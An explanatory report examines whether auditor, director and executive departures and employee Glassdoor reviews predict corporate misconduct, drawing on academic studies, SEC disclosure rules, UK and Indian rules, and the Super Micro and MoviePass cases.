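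Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Stevens used timing to separate worrying dismissals from ordinary ones. Companies usually choose the year's auditor in the first or second quarter, soon after filing the previous year's accounts. A company that dismisses its auditor later in the year has changed its mind within months, and Burks and Stevens suspect a dispute over the accounts is often the reason.

A study of about 1,400 auditor dismissals found that those in the third or fourth quarter, or during the audit work after the year's end, raised the chance of a later restatement by roughly 40 per cent (Roddel 2021, *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*). An earlier version of the paper reported a much stronger result, in which dismissals after the second quarter doubled the odds of a restatement over the next two years and quadrupled the odds of a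 serious weakness in the company's financial controls (Roddel 2017, *Investors*).

The 40 per cent figure is the better one to use because it comes from the version that the *Journal of Accounting and Public Policy* accepted, although people still quote the doubling. The change from odds to chances does not explain the gap between the two figures. Doubling the odds of an event with a 10 per cent chance raises the chance to about 18 per cent, an increase of more than 80 per cent.

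Kim and colleagues studied the most extreme timing, in which a company changes auditor after its financial year has ended but before the auditor has reported on the accounts. These cases made up about 10 per cent of all auditor changes between 2003 and 2017. Compared with other companies that changed auditor, these were more likely to receive a going-concern opinion, in which the auditor doubts that the company can stay in business, and to announce a restatement during their first year with the new firm. Their share prices also fell further around the change. *Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk* (2019) treated a change as planned if it came between the audit report and the shareholders' meeting, and as abrupt at any other time. Abrupt changes were more strongly linked to signs of a risky client.

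The timing of an auditor's exit is much more useful than the company's explanation of it. Companies must disclose disagreements with a departing auditor, but Burks and Stevens found that these disclosures did not predict restatements, and that companies reported disputes no more often after late dismissals than after early ones. Kim and colleagues found that companies whose auditor changes came later, and looked riskier, disclosed fewer problems. When Suffolk Bancorp dismissed Grant Thornton in the middle of its 2011 audit, it reported a disagreement over how to calculate part of its allowance for bad loans but said this was not the reason for the dismissal.

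Some late changes are innocent. Kim and colleagues point out that managers may know their business better than the auditor does and want a firm that understands it. In 2010 the SEC asked Blue Wave Group why it had fired its auditor. The company replied that the auditor had overstated its expertise, and that Blue Wave's main contact there was "an associate still in school, not a seasoned professional". Blue Wave had an interest in blaming the auditor, but its reply was far more specific than a normal filing. Burks has suggested that the SEC ask such questions routinely.

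### Old errors that a new auditor finds

A restatement may follow a change of auditor because the new firm, like a new finance chief, notices mistakes that its predecessor missed. The new firm has not approved the accounts before, so it has no past judgement to defend. A new auditor could also cause a restatement by making its own mistakes, especially if it has only a few weeks to learn the business. Both kinds of restatement would add to the PCAOB's 29 per cent, because the staff counted every auditor change in the year before the announcement, whatever the reason.

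The timing results count against the first of these explanations. A new auditor examines the same past accounts whether it arrives in February or November, and has more time to find errors if it arrives in February. If the pattern arose because new auditors notice errors their predecessors missed, early dismissals should lead to at least as many restatements as late ones, but Burks and Stevens found that they led to fewer.

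The explanation that a new auditor is hurried fits Burks and Stevens's timing results better. Earlier researchers favoured it, but Burks and Stevens reject it too, according to their abstract, which Marsh reproduces in *Burks Paper Accepted by JAPP*. Their analyses pointed to growing conflict between the company and the outgoing auditor, which the company had not disclosed. They had to infer the conflict because, by their account, companies rarely report it, so this conclusion is less firm than the timing pattern.

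Knowing which years' accounts a company restated would help explain the error. If the new auditor had approved them, haste is a likely cause. The cause is harder to infer when the old auditor approved them, because that auditor may have missed the error, or may have accepted it for years and lost the job for finally objecting.

Auditors can also resign after a restatement rather than before it. In *Evidence on the association between financial restatements and auditor resignations*, Huang and Scholz estimate that a restatement sharply increases the odds that the auditor will resign. The effect seems to come mainly from restatements that involved fraud, turned a profit into a loss, or were serious enough for a press release. After a resignation, companies with severe restatements were more likely to hire a smaller auditor. Huang and Scholz interpret this as auditors learning from the restatement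 that the client is riskier than they had thought.

These resignations come too late to give early warning, as do many finance chiefs' exits around accounting irregularities. The PCAOB staff excluded the resignations by counting only auditor changes that came before the announcement. Even so, if a company restated twice and lost its auditor over the first restatement, the figures could count that departure as one that came before the second.

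### Ernst & Young's resignation from Super Micro

Super Micro Computer makes computer servers in San Jose, California. In 2017 its audit committee investigated how it recorded sales, and several employees resigned the following year. Nasdaq removed its shares from trading for a time, and in 2020 the company paid $17.5 million to settle an SEC investigation, without admitting or denying the allegations. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, left during this period, returned as a consultant in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023. The company's shares rose 246 per cent in 2023, and it joined the S&P 500 in March 2024, according to NBC New York.

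Ernst & Young (EY), one of the four largest accounting firms, was auditing Super Micro for the first time, for the year to 30 June 2024. In late July it told the audit committee that it was worried about governance, transparency and financial controls. The board appointed the lawyer Susie Giordano as a director and the only member of a special committee to investigate. In August the short seller Hindenburg Research published allegations about the company, and in September the press reported a Justice Department inquiry, as Capital Brief recounts. Outsiders therefore had reasons to doubt Super Micro before EY left, although EY had taken its concerns to the audit committee before Hindenburg published its allegations.

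EY resigned as Super Micro's auditor on 24 October, and the company disclosed it six days later. In its resignation letter, EY wrote that it could no longer rely on what management and the audit committee told it, and was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits* reports that EY had also questioned the company's commitment to integrity and whether its board could oversee the chief executive, Charles Liang, independently. The shares fell 33 per cent in a day and 45 per cent over the week, according to Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro*. By comparison, Lynch found an average fall of less than 3 per cent for resignations with two filings.

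Super Micro's case had every feature that researchers associate with a bad exit. EY resigned in the middle of the audit, and the company had no replacement ready. On 18 November, 25 days after EY left, Super Micro announced that it had appointed BDO USA, a large firm outside the Big Four.

On 2 December the special committee rejected EY's position. Its lawyers and forensic accountants had collected more than nine million documents and interviewed 68 people, according to Super Micro Computer's *Form 8-K* (2024). They found no evidence of misconduct by managers or the board, and concluded that the facts did not support EY's resignation. They reviewed 52 sales, including two that EY had singled out, and did not disagree with how the company had recorded any of them. Super Micro's shares rose about 29 per cent.

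The same filing shows why EY might have doubted what it was told. Super Micro had brought back, as employees or contractors, nine people who resigned after the 2017 investigation. The committee found that the company had sometimes failed to tell the audit committee or the auditor promptly. In June 2024, for example, it signed a consulting contract with one of the nine, its former finance chief, without telling EY first. The committee held the current finance chief, David Weigand, mainly responsible for these lapses but found no bad faith, and recommended that the company hire a new finance chief.

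A critic interviewed by CFO Dive said the committee had "whitewashed the allegations" and called for the full report to be released. The company published only a summary, so outsiders had to decide whether to trust the auditor, who was blunt but gave few details, or the detailed investigation that the company had commissioned.

On 25 February 2025 Supermicro filed audited results for the year whose accounts EY had declined to approve, and it did not restate earlier figures (Supermicro, 2025). BDO found that the accounts gave a fair picture, but CFO Dive reports that it also gave an adverse opinion on the company's controls over financial reporting. EY had therefore been right to worry about the controls, but no evidence had emerged that the published figures were wrong. A study that measured misconduct by restatements would count EY's exit as a false alarm.

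On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging Liaw, along with a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor, with conspiring to break export controls. The three allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due to stand trial in March 2027. In October 2026 a consultant to the company pleaded guilty over the scheme (MLex, *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US*). Prosecutors have not charged the company.

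Prosecutors allege that the smuggling was well under way by about May 2024, which would mean it was happening when EY raised its concerns and throughout the special committee's investigation. The committee reviewed 11 export transactions that EY had flagged and saw no evidence that anyone at Super Micro had tried to evade the rules or knew that products might be diverted. The company's summary did not identify those transactions, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them were part of the alleged scheme. Nothing published shows that EY knew about the scheme, and investors who read its letter in October 2024 would have been much more likely to expect false accounts than smuggling.

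Whether EY's resignation predicted misconduct depends on which offences are counted and for how long. The indictment and the guilty plea meet the definition used here, which includes formal allegations. But they came 17 and almost 24 months after the resignation, so a study that stopped counting after a year, as Fahlenbrach and colleagues did with directors, would have missed both. They also concern exports, whereas an auditor's resignation is supposed to be evidence about a company's accounts. An auditor's general distrust of managers could reasonably raise the estimated chance of both export and accounting offences, but it is weaker evidence of either than a specific accusation.

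Some of EY's broader doubts about management remain unresolved. In August 2026 Super Micro announced that a second internal investigation, led by two independent directors, had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged smuggling, that the company had sold controlled products to banned customers, or that its past accounts were unreliable. The company dismissed some sales, technical support and business development staff for breaking its policies. Gerut also reports that the SEC and a federal grand jury had demanded documents from Super Micro, and that Taiwanese authorities had detained four of its employees for questioning. The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe* (2 December 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that prosecutors had also sought information from Nvidia about the alleged diversion of Super Micro's products.

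Liaw's exit gave no warning, because he left the board the day after the indictment became public. Super Micro Computer's *Form 8-K* (2026) states that he had no disagreement with the company. His return in 2021 and the return of the nine others would have been more useful to know about, since they had left after an investigation and the company chose to have them back. Liaw's return to the board was public, but the company had not always told even its auditor about the others. Weigand was still finance chief in August 2026, although the company had said in December 2024 that it would replace him.

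## Laws that make companies report and explain departures

Super Micro published Ernst & Young's reasons for resigning, but when its co-founder left the board, it reported only that he had no disagreement with the company. American law permits this difference. A public company must normally report both kinds of exit to the SEC within four business days. It must describe its relations with a departing auditor in some detail, but it must explain a director's exit only if a disagreement caused it, and need not explain an executive's exit at all.

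### Directors and executives

Companies report these departures under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K. The strictest part applies when a director resigns, or refuses to stand for re-election, because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, provided an executive officer knows about the disagreement. It also applies when a director loses the seat for cause. The company must then:

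1. give the date and the director's committee seats, and briefly describe the disagreement that it believes led to the exit;
2. file any letter or other written correspondence from the director about the exit;
3. give the director a copy of its account no later than the day it files it;
4. let the director reply with a letter stating whether he or she agrees with that account;
5. file the reply within two business days of receiving it.

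For every other director, and for senior officers, the company has to report only that the person has left or is leaving, and when. These officers are the chief executive, president, chief financial officer, chief accounting officer, chief operating officer and any other "named executive officers", the highly paid executives whose pay the company must publish. Companies often add that a director had no disagreement with them, although the form doesn't require it.

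The rule therefore requires reasons for the departures of directors but not of finance chiefs, who usually know more about the accounts. If a finance chief quits rather than falsify the accounts, as Feng and colleagues suspect some do, the company can lawfully report just a name and a date.

Companies do not have to report some departures that outsiders would want to know about. According to SEC staff guidance, the rule applies once a director or officer gives notice of a decision to resign, but not while they are only discussing or considering it. Whether a conversation counts as notice depends on the facts. A board also does not have to file a Form 8-K when it decides not to renominate a director, so it can drop a critic at the next annual meeting without describing the disagreement.

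Companies must report when a covered officer loses the post but stays at the company, or when a finance chief temporarily hands over the job. This requirement would probably not have exposed the transfer of Enron's treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, because it covers treasurers only if they are among the named officers.

These rules took effect on 23 August 2004. Reed Smith's *SEC Adopts New Rules Requiring Public Companies to Report Additional Matters* traces them to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required companies to disclose important changes "on a rapid and current basis". Previously, a company had to report a director's disagreement on the form only if the director described it in a letter and asked for it to be published. Officers' exits were not reportable events, so Enron did not have to report Jeffrey Skilling's 2001 resignation on the form.

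The best-known enforcement case involved Hewlett-Packard. Thomas Perkins resigned from its board in May 2006 over its handling of an inquiry into leaks by directors, and the company reported his exit without giving a reason. A year later, the SEC ruled that he had resigned because of a disagreement about the company's practices. SEC staff still cite the order in their guidance. The company's investigators had obtained directors' and journalists' phone records by impersonating them, so an explanation would have pointed towards misconduct. However, Perkins learned how they had obtained the records only after he resigned.

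### Auditors

When an auditor leaves, the company must report it under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K and supply the details listed in Item 304 of Regulation S-K, a set of SEC rules on what filings must contain. A company about to publish a quarterly or annual report can disclose most Form 8-K events there instead, but not a change of auditor or a warning that investors can no longer rely on its published accounts (SEC, 2017).

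The company must state whether the auditor resigned, declined to be reappointed or was dismissed, and whether the audit committee or board approved the change. It must also report whether the auditor's opinions in the past two years contained reservations. It must disclose any disagreement over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if the two sides had not settled it. SEC staff explain that this covers disagreements from the start of the last two financial years until the auditor's departure.

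A company must disclose such a disagreement with a departing auditor even if the two sides settled it and even if it had nothing to do with the exit. Suffolk Bancorp, for example, reported a dispute with Grant Thornton over bad loans but denied that this was why it dismissed the firm. The rule for directors applies only when the disagreement caused the departure.

Item 304 also covers four "reportable events", which need not involve an argument. The company must disclose if the auditor told it that:

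- its internal controls were too weak to produce reliable accounts;
- the auditor could no longer rely on management's word, or was unwilling to be associated with its accounts;
- the auditor needed to expand the audit considerably, or had found something that might undermine the accounts, and left before it could investigate;
- the auditor had found something that did undermine the accounts, and left before the company resolved it.

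Ernst & Young's resignation letter to Super Micro repeated the second of these almost word for word, so some of its blunt language came from the legal test.

The company must give the auditor its account and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees and, if not, where it disagrees. The company files the letter within ten business days. An auditor that objects to the account can therefore contradict it publicly. But it can also agree with a short account that leaves out its private doubts, because Item 304 covers only what the auditor told the company or argued about with it. Burks and Stevens found that these disclosures did not predict restatements, which suggests that many real conflicts fall outside the rule.

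The auditor rules are older than those for directors. The SEC began requiring companies to report auditor changes and disagreements in the 1970s. It tightened the rules in 1988, partly to discourage "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for an auditor who will accept an accounting method that its current auditor rejects. A company must also disclose whether it consulted the new auditor on such accounting issues before hiring them.

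### A disagreement letter from MoviePass's parent company

The rules can make a departing insider's objections public through disagreement letters if the insider wants to speak. Carl Schramm was a director of Helios and Matheson Analytics, which owned MoviePass, a service that let subscribers see a film a day for $9.95 a month. He resigned with immediate effect on 25 August 2018, and the company filed his letter, *Carl J. Schramm Resignation Letter* (Schramm, 2018), as an exhibit to its Form 8-K.

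Schramm began with complaints that had built up over several months. He said he had often failed to get the information he requested about the company's finances, operations and strategy, and that managers had brought decisions to the board without leaving enough time to examine complex documents. A company in a hurry might treat its directors this way without breaking any law.

Schramm then wrote that over the previous eight weeks managers had apparently carried out significant transactions without the board's knowledge or approval, or at meetings called by email a few hours ahead. He learned of at least one meeting only after it had ended. The week before he resigned, he discovered that managers had withheld important information from the board for months. He concluded that his ability to do his job was "compromised beyond repair".

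Finally, he disclaimed responsibility for the company's registration statements, the documents it files before selling shares to the public, naming two from January and July 2018. Section 11 of the Securities Act makes directors liable to investors for false statements in these documents. A director has a defence if he resigns before the relevant part takes effect and tells the company and the SEC in writing that he will not be responsible for it. This gives a director who distrusts a planned share sale a legal reason to resign in writing. The *Puda Coal* and *Fuqi* decisions have the opposite effect, because they raise the fear that resigning may itself breach a director's duties.

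Schramm's letter was much stronger evidence than an unexplained exit, although he did not allege false accounts or identify the transactions or the information that managers had withheld. Its claims about meetings and approvals were specific enough for other directors to contradict, and a well-run company would rarely receive such a letter. An investor could also have asked the company which transactions he meant.

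However, the letter came after MoviePass had run short of cash, briefly shut down in July and abandoned its film-a-day offer. Two weeks after Schramm resigned, the parent company was worth $15 million, compared with the $1 billion its chairman, Ted Farnsworth, had once predicted. An analyst then listed the resignation among several red flags, according to Fortune (2018). Schramm's exit also meant that the company no longer met Nasdaq's rules on independent directors and audit committees, Fortune reported that November.

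Federal prosecutors charged Farnsworth in 2022, and he pleaded guilty to securities fraud in January 2025. The case concerned what investors had been told about the MoviePass business, including whether the $9.95 price was sustainable. Schramm's letter warned about the people running the company but did not mention those claims, so a reader could not have predicted which offence those people would later admit.

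### Britain and India

Britain and India both give departing insiders more of the job of explaining, though Britain does so mainly for auditors.

| Who leaves | United States | United Kingdom | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside director of a listed company | Company describes a disagreement if one caused the exit | Director tells the board of unresolved concerns | Company publishes the director's letter and detailed reasons |
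| Senior executive of a listed company | Fact and date | Fact and date, if on the board | Company publishes the resignation letter and reasons |
| Auditor of a listed company | Company's account, then the auditor's reply | Auditor's own statement of reasons | Auditor's own reasons |
| Auditor of a private company | No general duty to explain | Auditor's statement, with exceptions | Auditor's statement to the company registrar |

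Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, the auditor of a listed company must always send the company a statement of its reasons for leaving. The auditor of a private company must do the same unless its term has ended, or unless it is leaving for a routine reason listed in the Act and sees nothing that shareholders or creditors need to know. If the statement raises such matters, the company has 14 days to send it to shareholders or ask a court to stop it. The court can block the statement if the auditor is using it to gain needless publicity for defamatory claims. A resigning auditor with something to explain can also require the directors to call a shareholders' meeting.

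British directors have no similar platform. The UK Corporate Governance Code, which listed companies must follow or explain why they have not, asks a non-executive director who resigns with unresolved concerns to send the chair a written statement of them to circulate to the board. The statement may help the remaining directors, and an investigator could later find it. Investors do not see it, and outsiders learn only that the director has left unless the company or the director chooses to say more.

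India's securities regulator, SEBI, went further in 2018. When an independent director of a listed company resigns, the company must send the stock exchanges the resignation letter and the director's detailed reasons within seven days. The director must also confirm that there are no other material reasons. A director who cites other commitments to hide a dispute therefore has to make a false statement, whereas an American director can say nothing. In 2023, SEBI also required companies to publish the resignation letters of senior managers.

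A SEBI circular of October 2019 sets rules for auditors who resign before finishing their work. An auditor who resigns within 45 days of the end of a quarter must first report on that quarter's results. One who resigns later must also report on the next quarter, and one who has already signed off three quarters must complete the year's audit. An auditor who cannot get information from managers should take the problem directly to the chair of the audit committee. If the information still does not come, the auditor should disclaim an opinion on the accounts.

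The circular gives investors a report they would not otherwise have had. It should also reduce abrupt resignations in the middle of an audit, which American research found to be the most worrying kind. Investors would then have to look for the warning in the auditor's report. That is an improvement if the auditor explains the problem there, but an auditor obliged to stay might prefer to sign a cautious report and leave quietly.

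### How much the explanations reveal

American companies almost never admit that a director left over a disagreement. Eckstein and Granov counted four disclosed disagreements in 3,825 exits, which implies that investors learn almost nothing from a filing that reports none. Suppose that 77 of those exits, or 2 per cent, came from companies with false accounts. Even if those 77 included all four disclosed disagreements, 1.9 per cent of the exits with no reported disagreement (73 of 3,821) would still have come from such companies, so an investor who saw no reported disagreement would lower their estimate of the chance of false accounts by a tenth of a percentage point.

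Directors are more candid when they are not writing for investors. In a 2009 survey that Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite, about a quarter of departing directors were worried about liability or reputation. A quarter of the exits that Eckstein and Granov counted would be about 1,000. The comparison is rough, because their total includes executives and because a director can worry about being sued without disagreeing with anyone. Investors would still be interested in that worry, but companies do not have to report it.

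Bar-Hava, Huang, Segal and Segal compared the reasons directors gave for leaving with what was happening at their companies. According to Fahlenbrach and colleagues, an early version of the paper found that directors generally do not give the true reason. The researchers had to infer the true reasons, and some of the benign reasons directors gave may have been accurate but incomplete. For example, a director with four board seats may really be too busy, but may choose to leave the company that seems headed for trouble.

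Open disputes do occur, mostly at companies unlike those in the S&P 500. Agrawal and Chen studied 181 directors who resigned amid disputes at 80 small companies, according to Fahlenbrach and colleagues. On average, more than two directors resigned per company, so a typical dispute may have split the board and led several members to leave. Marshall's study of boardroom disputes covered 278 resignations. Both samples include only disputes that became public, so they cannot show what share of all disputes become public.

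Smaller companies may report more disputes because their boards quarrel more, or because their directors have less to lose from a quarrel. Directors of very large companies often sit on other prominent boards and hope for further invitations. The companies Agrawal and Chen studied may also have been in worse condition. Investors in small companies are more likely to see a disagreement letter than investors in large, well-known ones.

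The wording of Item 5.02 also makes benign explanations easy to give. The company writes the first account and decides whether the director's unease amounted to a disagreement. A director who has suspicions but has not argued with anyone may have no disagreement to report. The company must file written correspondence, but Eckstein and Granov note that a Delaware court has accepted spoken resignations as valid, so a cautious director can leave no letter to file. They also found that companies said a good deal about directors when appointing them and very little when the directors left.

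Eckstein and Granov propose making directors responsible for explaining their exits, and question why the rules treat officers differently. Making directors responsible and ending that difference would both bring American law closer to India's. They also want heavier SEC penalties, clearer law on when resigning breaches a director's duties, and defamation suits against directors who resign in bad faith. The defamation suits could backfire, because the company would decide whether to sue, and a director with sound but unproven suspicions would have one more reason to cite a busy schedule instead.

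### Exits the rules leave out

The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed on 13 November, would limit a company's named executive officers to its chief executive and finance chief. Most companies now have five or more. Item 5.02 uses the same definition, so companies would no longer have to report some executives' departures, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

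Companies would still have to report the departures of presidents, chief accounting officers and chief operating officers, because the form lists those jobs. The departures most likely to drop out of the required reports are those of highly paid lawyers, technical chiefs and division heads. At Enron, Lou Pai and Kenneth Rice had run divisions whose results or prospects the company misrepresented. Companies might still announce important exits voluntarily. The current rules continue to apply while the SEC takes comments. If it adopted the change in 2027, most companies would first have to use the new definition in the pay disclosures they publish in 2029.

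Item 304 could change as well. The SEC has been reviewing the rest of Regulation S-K to remove immaterial disclosures, and asked for comments by 13 April 2026, according to JD Supra's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K*. Since disclosed auditor disagreements have predicted little, a company could argue that disclosing them is immaterial. The better response would be to require more specific answers, as Burks did in proposing that the SEC question companies about late dismissals.

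Private American companies such as Theranos generally don't file Form 8-K. Britain requires private companies to report changes of director, so if Theranos had been British, the public register would have shown when Avie Tevanian left its board, but not why. It would have shown the departure of Henry Mosley, the finance chief Theranos dismissed, only if he had also been a director.

None of these rules requires a company to explain why a laboratory associate, staff accountant or safety engineer resigned. Since 2020, American public companies have had to describe their workforce, including the number of employees, in annual reports, but they can leave out how many people quit unless the figure is material to understanding the business. Even if Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz had worked at a listed company, it would not have had to disclose their resignations.

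## Employee reviews and staff turnover as signs of misconduct

Outsiders can learn about ordinary staff without relying on company filings. Employees rate their employers on websites such as Glassdoor and post their job histories on LinkedIn. Government payroll records, which researchers can use under strict conditions, show when people changed jobs and what they earned. Researchers have used all three sources to test whether staff behave differently at companies that are breaking the rules.

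Ordinary employees see less of a company's finances than directors or auditors do, but more of how it treats people. Campbell and Shang, in *Tone at the Bottom*, argue that staff often know about the conditions that lead to misconduct, such as sales targets, bonuses, internal rivalry and the behaviour of bosses, even if they never see an offence. One of their examples is Wells Fargo, the American bank whose staff opened about two million accounts that customers had not asked for. A cashier there could tell that the sales targets were unrealistic without seeing the bank's books.

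Accounting fraud is harder for ordinary staff to spot because a few executives can usually arrange it. Jung Ho Choi, an accounting professor at Stanford, says in Walsh's *The Trickle-Down Tragedy of Corporate Fraud* (2021) that most employees at fraudulent companies "have no idea of the risks" until the day they lose their jobs. Employee reviews should therefore give better warning of unpaid overtime or mis-selling than of accounting fraud, yet two of the three main studies of Glassdoor concern accounting fraud.

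### Star ratings and accounting fraud

Glassdoor users rate an employer from one to five stars overall, and separately for things like senior leadership and culture. They must contribute something before they can read what others have written. This rule brings in people with moderate opinions, who might not otherwise contribute.

In *Corporate Culture and Financial Reporting Risk*, Ji, Rozenbaum and Welch (2017) tested whether a company's average employee rating for the year was lower in years for which the SEC later alleged fraud in an enforcement release. Their sample covered 14,282 company-years from 2008 to 2015. After they controlled for twelve financial characteristics, industry, year and the absence of reviews for some companies, each extra star in the overall rating was associated with odds of fraud about a third lower. A company rated below average by a typical amount, about 0.8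 of a star, would have nearly 40 per cent higher odds of fraud than one with an average rating, which would raise a 2 per cent estimate of the chance of fraud to 2.8 per cent.

Ratings were also low in the year before the fraud, but in the year after, the link was weaker and not statistically significant. Ji and colleagues conclude that a bad workplace leads to fraud, not the other way round. They describe a "boiler room" in which managers who cannot reach their targets push staff harder and, if that fails, falsify the figures. By this explanation, staff give low ratings because they are under pressure, even if they know nothing about the accounts.

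These results are based on very few frauds. Ji and colleagues report that their yes-or-no measure of fraud has an average of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.024. That standard deviation implies that about 0.06 per cent of the cases are "yes", or about eight of the 14,282 company-years. A fraud can last more than a year, so there may have been fewer than eight companies. Eight cases are far too few to separate the effect of ratings from those of twelve financial characteristics, and Ji and colleagues also split the sample by board independence and, separately, by how centralised the company was.

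Many of the ratings are also based on few reviews. In 2008 half of the companies had three or fewer, so one angry reviewer could change a company's average a lot. By 2015 the median had risen to eleven. The timing result depends on very few cases, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the fraud year and the year after overlap.

Ji and colleagues repeated the test with shareholder class actions, which affected about 2.5 per cent of company-years, or some 360. That was enough cases to measure the link with ratings, unlike in the earlier test. The link was still statistically significant but nearly disappeared, as an extra star went with odds of a lawsuit only about 4 per cent lower on the same scale. They counted each lawsuit in the year it was filed, when the bad news may already have been public, which would if anything make ratings look like a better signal.

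### Do unhappy staff commit more fraud or expose more of it?

Ji and colleagues raise a second explanation for their main result, that unhappy staff are more likely to report fraud. If, to use invented figures, 2 per cent of companies falsified their accounts regardless of how their staff felt, and the authorities caught 30 per cent of the offenders with unhappy staff but 20 per cent of those with contented staff, known frauds would be one and a half times as common at the unhappy companies (0.6 against 0.4 per cent), even though actual fraud was equally common in both groups.

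The explanation is plausible because staff expose a good deal of fraud. Ji and colleagues cite research by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, who found that employees, the media and industry regulators were better at detecting corporate fraud than investors, auditors or the SEC. According to *When Employees Speak Up*, a paper on securities lawsuits, shareholders who sue must produce evidence that managers intended to deceive them, and their lawyers increasingly get it from former employees who act as confidential witnesses. A company with many resentful former employees is therefore presumably easier to sue.

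Low employee ratings may predict whether staff will expose fraud rather than whether a company commits it. They are useful in either case to an investor who fears a scandal, since a fraud that staff are likely to expose is the kind that will hurt the share price. But they could mislead a regulator looking for hidden fraud, by pointing to companies where staff are likely to come forward anyway and away from those where nobody will.

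### Thirteen quarters of misconduct

*Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* (Zhou and Makridis, 2019) uses employee reviews from 2008 to 2016 to measure how a company's ratings changed in the years when, according to the SEC, it was misreporting. The overall rating fell by 0.20 standard deviations during the misconduct, and in the years after the misconduct became public it was 0.32 standard deviations below its earlier level. Because each company is compared with itself, the result cannot come from some companies always having unhappier staff. It could still come from which cases the SEC detected, since companies whose staff became unhappy during the misconduct may have been more likely to be caught.

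The fall in ratings during the misconduct was concentrated among older staff and people who worked in the same state as the headquarters. Ratings from staff in other states rose slightly. Zhou and Makridis infer that employees close to senior management had private information. That is reasonable, but the "boiler room" explanation fits as well, because executives can most easily push people near the headquarters to meet a target. The estimated fall for headquarters staff, 1.89 standard deviations, is too large to be credible on a five-star scale and probably reflects a few reviewers at a few companies.

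Zhou and Makridis then tested whether ratings improve forecasts of misconduct. They started with a standard model that uses only a company's accounts, and added four kinds of rating and a measure of how much reviewers disagreed on each. The model flagged any quarter when a company's estimated chance of misconduct was above the sample average.

| | Accounts only | Accounts and ratings |
|---|---|---|
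| Misconduct quarters caught | 8 of 13 (61.54%) | 11 of 13 (84.62%) |
| False alarms | 891 of 5,356 (16.64%) | 954 of 5,217 (18.29%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Chance that an alarm is correct | 0.9% | 1.1% |

The rise from 61.54 to 84.62 per cent amounts to three more quarters out of thirteen. A company that falsified its accounts for a year would supply four of the thirteen, so the whole gain could come from one company. Even if the ratings were useless and only reshuffled the borderline cases, three changes would all be improvements one time in eight.

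The real odds of a chance result are higher than that, because Zhou and Makridis tested the model on the same quarters they used to fit it. Adding eight variables to a model with only 13 cases of misconduct will nearly always improve the fit, even if the variables are unrelated to misconduct. A fair test would apply the fitted model to companies or years not used to fit it. Because misconduct occurred in only 13 of more than 5,000 quarters, about 99 in 100 alarms were false even with the ratings included.

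Zhou and Makridis advise regulators against closely monitoring Glassdoor, because companies can manipulate the ratings and choose when to do it. A company under suspicion has the most to gain from asking loyal staff to post five-star reviews. Reviewers also don't represent the whole staff. More than half of those in the study were between 25 and 39, and only about one in nine was over 50, yet older staff were among those whose ratings fell during misconduct. The employees best placed to notice misconduct thus seem to write few of the reviews.

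### Words instead of stars

Star ratings may be the least useful part of a review. *Online Appendix 1* to Campbell and Shang's paper quotes a Wells Fargo employee who complained in 2012 of low pay, micromanagement and unethical reporting, writing that "Everyone lies about their numbers". The *Los Angeles Times* published its first major exposé of the bank's sales practices in December 2013, and regulators fined the bank in 2016. Another reviewer wrote that there were no drawbacks but some sales goals were hard to achieve. Both reviewers gave the bank four or five stars for its culture.

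Campbell and Shang therefore counted the words in reviews instead of using star ratings. They took their records of misconduct from Violation Tracker, a database of penalties published by the research group Good Jobs First. They compared reviews written before a company committed a violation with reviews of similar companies that later committed none, and gave more weight to words that were more common before violations. They then added up the weighted words to give each company three scores a year, one each for what reviewers liked, what they disliked and what they advised managers to do.

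Some of the heavily weighted words are unsurprising, such as "unethical", "harass" and "hazard". Others describe pay, shifts and pressure from managers, and a few are less obvious, such as "Saturday" and "Thanksgiving". Campbell and Shang suggest that staff mention holidays when they are made to work on them, which is a sign of a high-pressure workplace. Words about bureaucracy, strategy and crisis tended to come before criminal violations, while words about daily treatment tended to come before violations that staff could see for themselves.

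Campbell and Shang, unlike Zhou and Makridis, tested their forecasts on data they had not used to build the model. They report that the word scores improved on predictions based on company size, financial performance, press coverage, industry and past violations. The gain was greatest over longer periods and for companies with little record of misconduct, which outsiders know least about. The word scores were only weakly related to the star ratings, so the two measures contain different information.

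The full model explained 31.5 per cent of the variation in violations in the test data, as measured by pseudo R-squared, a measure of fit. With two years of history instead of one, it explained 35 per cent. These figures are for all the predictors together, of which a company's past violations were the strongest. The word scores came second in the version with two years of history. Recent violations are therefore the best starting point for predicting which companies will break a rule next year, and the reviews are useful mainly for companies with a clean record.

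The word scores would be a poor guide to accounting fraud, because the study covers 67 types of violation, from false accounts to breaches of overtime, nursing home and railway safety rules. A review that complains about unpaid overtime is almost direct evidence of an overtime violation. Such cases probably make the forecasts look better than they would for a fraud that only a few people in the finance department know about.

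Detection is a problem here as well, perhaps a bigger one. Employees angry about discrimination or unpaid wages are the people who complain to the authorities, and their complaints can lead to the penalties in the database. Campbell and Shang found that their scores rose before whistleblower complaints, and they present this as a sign that the scores pick up misconduct early. But the scores would also rise before complaints if they measured how ready staff were to complain.

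Violation records are also skewed towards large companies. A retailer with 2,000 shops will have more inspections and more disgruntled staff than one with 20, so it will almost certainly break some rule in any year, even if each shop is just as well run. It will also have more reviews. Campbell and Shang include size and industry in their model, and size mattered less once they added two years of past violations. But a record of only whether a company had any violation is still a poor measure of how badly it behaves for its size.

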